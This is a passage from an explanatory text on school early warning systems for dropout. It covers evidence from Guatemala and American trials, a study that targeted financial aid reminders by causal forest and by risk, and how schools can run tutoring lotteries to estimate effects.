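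In Guatemala, the education minister's letter and the training both stressed that schools must not stigmatize the children on the list. Two months after the training, principals in the programme expected fewer of their pupils to drop out than principals in the control group did. These higher expectations were for pupils in general, in schools with and without the list, so they are little evidence of how teachers saw the listed children. The comparison of dropout with and without the list is also too imprecise to rule out a small harm.

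To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the help the same. They could offer tutoring to a group of flagged students and randomly choose which students' teachers learn of the flag. If the students whose teachers knew did worse, the label would be the likely reason. None of the trials described here did this. Schools worried about labeling can offer help without calling students at-risk in the invitation.

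### The highest risk and the largest gain

Early warning systems usually direct help to the students at highest risk. This was the best policy in the invented school of 1,000, where tutoring helped high-risk students most, but real programmes do not always benefit those students most.

Diplomas Now, for example, is an American programme that combines school reform with early warnings and individual support. Education Week (2016) reported no improvement after the first year of a randomized trial among the two thirds of new high school students who already had poor grades or other warning signs in eighth grade. One evaluator suggested that these students might need more time, or more help than this intensive programme provided. In Guatemala, by contrast, nearly all the benefit went to children at high risk. The estimated reduction in dropout was about 3 points for those at the highest risk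 and close to zero for those at the lowest, who would have stayed in school anyway.

These results are compatible because which students gain most depends on the kind of help. Students who are almost certain to succeed have little to gain from any programme, while students in the most serious difficulty may gain little from a weak one.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could do without individual risk scores. Their model used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of students it placed at highest risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the 11% chosen by a model that also used individual records. If an intervention raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone not already nearly certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. This result depends on the intervention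 working equally well for both groups. Students with better attendance in a poor district may respond differently from students who rarely come to school, and a risk score cannot show which would benefit more.

### Reminders about financial aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested whether it is better to choose whom to nudge by risk or by estimated effect. American college students have to apply for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the deadline for priority. In 2017, researchers randomly assigned half of 25,167 community college students in New York to get extra texts and emails reminding them to apply. Of the students assigned to get the extra reminders, 43% applied by the deadline, compared with 37% of the others. In a second trial in 2018, the shares were 50% and 38%.

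Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the college could have sent reminders to only half of the students. One rule was to choose those least likely to apply without a reminder, as a typical early warning system would. Another used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits students into groups so that the effect of the reminders differs as much as possible between them, and combines the results of thousands of such splits. Because the reminders were assigned at random, they could estimate how each rule would have performed. They tested each rule on students whose results they had not used to build it.

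| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | One half |
| Those with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects according to a simpler model | 75% |

Choosing the students at highest risk was worse than choosing at random. The lower-risk half, who were more likely to apply anyway, therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the benefit.

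The simpler model in the last row first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If it multiplied them by 1.5, a 5% chance would rise to 7.3%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 90% chance to 93.1%. Students with a chance near 50% gain the most, so they are sent reminders first. This model did better than the causal forest because the forest's estimates of the reminder's effect were noisy even with 25,000 students, whereas the chance of applying was fairly easy to predict.

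The effect on high-risk students was small partly because some of them had already left college. Students who were no longer enrolled had less use for next year's aid, and the reminders worked less well for them. Other high-risk students may have had difficulties that no text message could solve. Athey and colleagues found no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone, so the students at highest risk gained less but were not harmed.

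These results apply to a cheap reminder and an early deadline, and some students who missed that deadline may have applied later. Tutoring could easily show a different pattern. A college may also decide that it owes most to the students in greatest difficulty, even if they are harder to help. It should then look for stronger help for them, because a reminder that works mainly for other students would do little for either group if only those in greatest difficulty received it.

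### When a school has too few places

A school can learn whether its own tutoring works without a research department. It mostly needs to keep good records of the decisions it already makes and to hold a lottery when it has more eligible students than places.

Whenever someone flags a student, the school should record the date, who or what raised the flag, and the reason. If a model produced a score, the school should save the score and the model version, because a later update may replace both. The record should include students who were flagged and got no help, and those who left before help began. It should also show what was offered, what the student attended and when, and why staff made any exception to a cut-off. Without these facts, a later analyst who knows which students had a tutor in March may not be able to tell which students could have had one in January.

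Suppose a school has 100 flagged students and 30 tutoring places. Staff give 10 places to students they believe cannot wait. They judge another 40 to be about equally suitable for the remaining 20 places, and the last 50 to need tutoring less. The school closes the list of 40 and then draws 20 names at random. It would have had to turn away 20 of these students even without a draw, and a draw is arguably fairer than first come, first served.

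The comparison includes only the 40 students in the draw. The 10 urgent cases had no chance of going without a tutor and the other 50 had no chance of getting one, so neither group has any overlap. Staff can give some students in the draw a better chance than others, as long as they record each student's chance. An analyst then knows the true propensity score and can weight by it without guessing why some students had better chances.

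Some students who win a place will not use it. The analyst should nevertheless compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, to avoid the self-selection that distorts figures from drop-in tutoring. Suppose that over several years 43% of the winners drop out, against 50% of the losers, and that 75% of the winners get tutoring, along with 5% of the losers, who find it elsewhere. If winning a place affects dropout only through tutoring, the effect on students who get tutoring because they won is:

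(43 − 50) / (0.75 − 0.05) = −10 percentage points

A lottery at one school is far too small to measure the effect on dropout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dropout from 50% to 40%, a comparison needs about 385 students in each group. Ten schools that each drew lots for 40 places among 80 students would have enough in a single year, if nearly all the winners attended. A school on its own could combine several years of lotteries, or start with attendance and course grades, which give an earlier answer. It would be unlikely to find out which kinds of student gain the most, since that was hard even with 25,000 students.

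Those who lose the draw can still get help later. The control schools in Faria and colleagues' trial were due to get EWIMS after a year, and students who lose an autumn draw could be offered spring places first. The comparison then has to end when the spring tutoring starts, so it can cover autumn attendance and grades but not graduation.
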